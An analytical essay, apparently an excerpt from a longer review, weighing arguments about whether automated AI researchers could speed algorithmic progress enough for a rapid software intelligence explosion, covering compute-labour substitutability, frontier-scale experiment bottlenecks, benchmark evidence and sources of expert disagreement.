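Greenblatt concedes that the two steps differ in several ways. People lose time when they start a project or switch between tasks, so cutting a year to a week probably hurts more than stretching a year to 50 years helps. To compensate, he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than the average. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp gains more researchers as good as the few NormalCorp already has. The thought experiment also assumes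 that 200,000 AIs would have as wide a range of ideas as a human group.

The most serious concession concerns the balance between labour and compute. A company tends to hire until another dollar spent on staff is worth as much as another dollar spent on chips. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, a large cut to either from that point can reduce output a lot, while a large increase in either can add little. Similarly, a farm would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of its water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much.

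The table below uses the CES formula to show how much this matters. It gives labour and compute equal weight, multiplies and divides labour by 160, and ignores quality. As before, σ measures how easily labour can replace compute.

| σ | SlowCorp: times slower | AutomatedCorp: times faster | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | None |
| 0.91 | 17 | 9 | 1,024 times faster |
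| 0.83 | 23 | 7 | 32 times faster |
| 0.71 | 39 | 4 | 6 times faster |

The steps are symmetric only when σ is 1. When σ is 0.71, SlowCorp makes very little progress, but AutomatedCorp is only four times as fast as NormalCorp. A reader can therefore agree with Greenblatt about SlowCorp and still reject the factor of 20. The comparison supports a large speed-up only if labour can replace compute fairly well, which is the point in dispute.

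Greenblatt replies that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, this growth should have made one of them nearly useless at some point. Suppose effective labour grew 100-fold over the same period and the two are in balance today. With σ at 0.71, 1% more labour in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.01%. This is hard to believe, because small teams were making large advances at the time.

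Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds reasons to distrust low estimates of σ taken from other industries. Those estimates imply that unlimited labour could speed up research by a factor of between 2 and 100. But they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, and a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or more able ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

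A comment on *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI R&D* argues that even if additional workers cannot replace compute, faster or more capable workers might. Past spending would not show this, because companies could hire more people but could not buy much extra speed or ability.

Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the 160-fold increase in labour makes research 7 to 13 times as fast, so limited compute could slow the later stages of a takeoff without preventing the early ones.

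### Experiments near frontier scale

Greenblatt's argument from history is much weaker if total compute is the wrong unit. One commenter on the thought experiment argues that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. This number has not grown ten-million-fold, because the largest models have grown too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found that labour could hardly replace compute when it counted compute this way.

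Small experiments also can't always show whether a method will work at large scale. The same commenter doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because such models are too weak to show whether the methods work. Another commenter notes that many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, or even harm them. That commenter, who does not work at a frontier company, guesses that companies usually test a new training method within a factor of 100 of the final scale. If so, 200,000 brilliant AIs would spend most of their time waiting for a few large experiments.

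Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were the true bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, but it didn't. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips during that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell.

Greenblatt suggests that a company could also plan a smaller final training run. AutomatedCorp might use a thousandth of the compute for that run, so that it could run many experiments near that size. Greenblatt estimates that this would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, the company would recover four years in about two and a half months. The commenter agreed that this strategy was plausible.

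Greenblatt also points out that the strongest form of the objection implies that today's algorithms will be useless for much larger models. Yet developers still use the transformer, the basic design of most language models, which they adopted when models were far smaller. One commenter accepted that such gains accumulate, but thought that each new one needed more resources.

None of these replies fully deals with a related problem, which is that some improvements may work only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, have become 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is

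C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes C ten times as large, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. A laboratory with fixed hardware would then stop progressing even if its experiments cost nothing. It also weakens Forethought's reply, because growing training runs may have been what kept algorithmic progress going as near-frontier experiments became rarer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this kind of bottleneck suggestive, but considers the evidence shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways around it.

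### Methods fitted to today's ratio of people to chips

Another commenter objects to SlowCorp itself, because its staff would hardly know what to do with 625,000 H100s per person and could not complete an ordinary pretraining run in a week. SlowCorp has less labour than NormalCorp, and it also has to use methods designed for a completely different ratio of people to chips. AutomatedCorp has more labour but no corresponding advantage in methods, so the harm that unsuitable methods do to SlowCorp is no reason to expect a matching gain for AutomatedCorp.

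The fairer comparison would be a SlowCorp in a world where labour had always been this scarce. Its training runs might finish in a day, and software might already plan most of its experiments. The commenter still expects this SlowCorp to be slower than today's companies, but cannot guess by how much.

The same commenter concedes that AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour to redesign its methods. Forethought makes a similar argument, based on a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones. In the short run, a factory with limited machinery can't make good use of many new workers, but over time people invent production methods that can. Forethought thinks fast AIs might invent such methods in days or weeks.

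That may be optimistic, since the AIs would have to test their new methods in experiments that don't run 50 times as fast. Also, if much of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from unsuitable methods, its slowness is weak evidence of how fast AutomatedCorp would be, and the factor of 20 loses most of its support.

### What experiments show when compute is fixed

The most direct evidence on fixed experiment compute comes from Jaffe and Sherburn. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 used GPU time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on experiment compute, the same gain throughout a laboratory would make its research on algorithms about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45). A 20-fold speedup from better experiments alone would require an efficiency multiplier of about 780. The multiplier would reach that level in about two years if it kept doubling every three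 months, but the trend covers less than one year of models.

TasteVal compares labour of different quality, while the takeoff argument is mainly about adding more labour while using the same chips. The closest test of this is the one in which Opus 5.0 thought for longer. The results suggest that more labour helps when compute is fixed, but with diminishing returns.

Newer models also keep improving their results for longer. In the last 10 of 40 GPU-hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. This makes it less likely that AI researchers will soon run out of useful experiments, though 40 hours on one GPU is very little compute for a laboratory.

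All of this evidence comes from easily scored tasks, which may not represent research. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes less than ten minutes, and the tasks don't require coordinating with other researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their own tasks at 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's earlier time-horizon tasks. They acknowledge that the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

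They can also partly reply that hiding the scoring rule only roughly halved the models' multipliers. If that holds generally, AI would be only about one doubling, or three months at the current rate, behind on messier problems. But the test covered just four tasks, and the models still had clear instructions and a fixed goal.

A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* suggests that AIs may do well on very large software projects partly because such projects are easy to divide and delegate. The commenter expects less impressive results on work that one could not hand to a "giant team of low-context humans". Success with thousands of copies on a divisible project is therefore weak evidence that the same copies could replace a researcher who has to keep a whole problem in mind.

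According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared AI and human decisions from actual AI research, and Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But a laboratory could make better decisions most of the time and still not progress much faster, because its pace also depends on how much each decision matters and how long its experiments take.

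### From faster research to a takeoff within months

Suppose automation makes research 20 times as fast. If software efficiency doubled every six months before automation, the first doubling afterwards takes nine days. In the simplest model, whether the pace then rises or falls depends on r, the returns to research.

If r is 0.7, progress slows from the start, but the laboratory still gets about nine doublings in the first year, which would take four and a half years at the old rate. If r is 0.4, it gets about four doublings, or two years' worth. A takeoff could therefore be dramatic for a year without being self-sustaining. Greenblatt similarly finds it hard to see returns being so poor that, if automation makes research more than 20 times as fast, the next year would bring less than three years' worth of overall AI progress.

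The reverse is also possible. If r is 1.2 but the first doubling takes five years, progress keeps accelerating, but the whole series of doublings takes about 46 years. The returns would be high enough for an explosion in the mathematical sense, though nothing dramatic would happen within months.

Returns may also fall suddenly when AI is good at improving only part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, reducing the compute one of them needs by a factor of a thousand cuts total compute by only about half. After that, progress depends on the process that AI has not learned to improve.

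Extra chips may not fully make up for having less calendar time. With 50 years, AutomatedCorp could spend five years on a training run using 50,000 H100s. The real company would have to finish the same run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million H100s, and some steps may have to wait for others however many chips it uses. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difficulty and suggest imagining chips whose speed also changes by a factor of 50.

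That isolates the effect of labour, but in a real takeoff the AIs would have to wait for experiments to run. AIs that work at 50 times human speed would lose as much working time during a one-week training run as people would lose in 50 weeks. If each important discovery depended on the result of the previous week-long run, the laboratory could make at most 52 a year.

Forethought's overall estimate, which combines speed with the limits on compute, is a 10–40% chance that a laboratory could increase its effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Forethought's later article *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not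 stop it from accelerating.

Progress inside a laboratory may also outpace its effects outside. Toner and colleagues point out that AI that is excellent at AI research may still need new data, or long periods of trial and error, before it can run a factory or develop a drug. The delay would be short if AI could learn new tasks from a few examples, and longer if each task needed its own slow real-world experiments.

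### Why experts disagree

Toner and colleagues' report describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but held very different views on how likely it was.

The report traces much of the disagreement to four pictures of automation. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of research, and the productivity gain rises from 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In the second, AI takes over just as much of the work, but the returns are too low to sustain progress. In the third, AI automates only certain activities, so the remaining ones limit the pace of research. In the fourth, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can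 do.

For a while, all four pictures would look much the same from outside. In each, AI would write more code, finish longer tasks and cost less than people on many of them. These observations are about money, task length and the number of copies. The pictures differ mainly in whether any work remains that only people can do, how much progress the available experiments allow and whether returns diminish.

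Each side can also explain away results that seem to favour the other. In 2025, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general ability, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted rapid improvement. GPT-6 Astra now completes most tasks on a demanding test of computer use, which supports the prediction of rapid improvement. But someone who expects slow progress can reply that AI companies automated this skill because it was easy to define and score, and that the remaining skills are harder. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance.

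Better-designed tests might narrow the disagreement, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) attributes mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would help a great deal but doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, the laboratory is short of compute, and a million more AI researchers would mostly be idle because they couldn't run their experiments.
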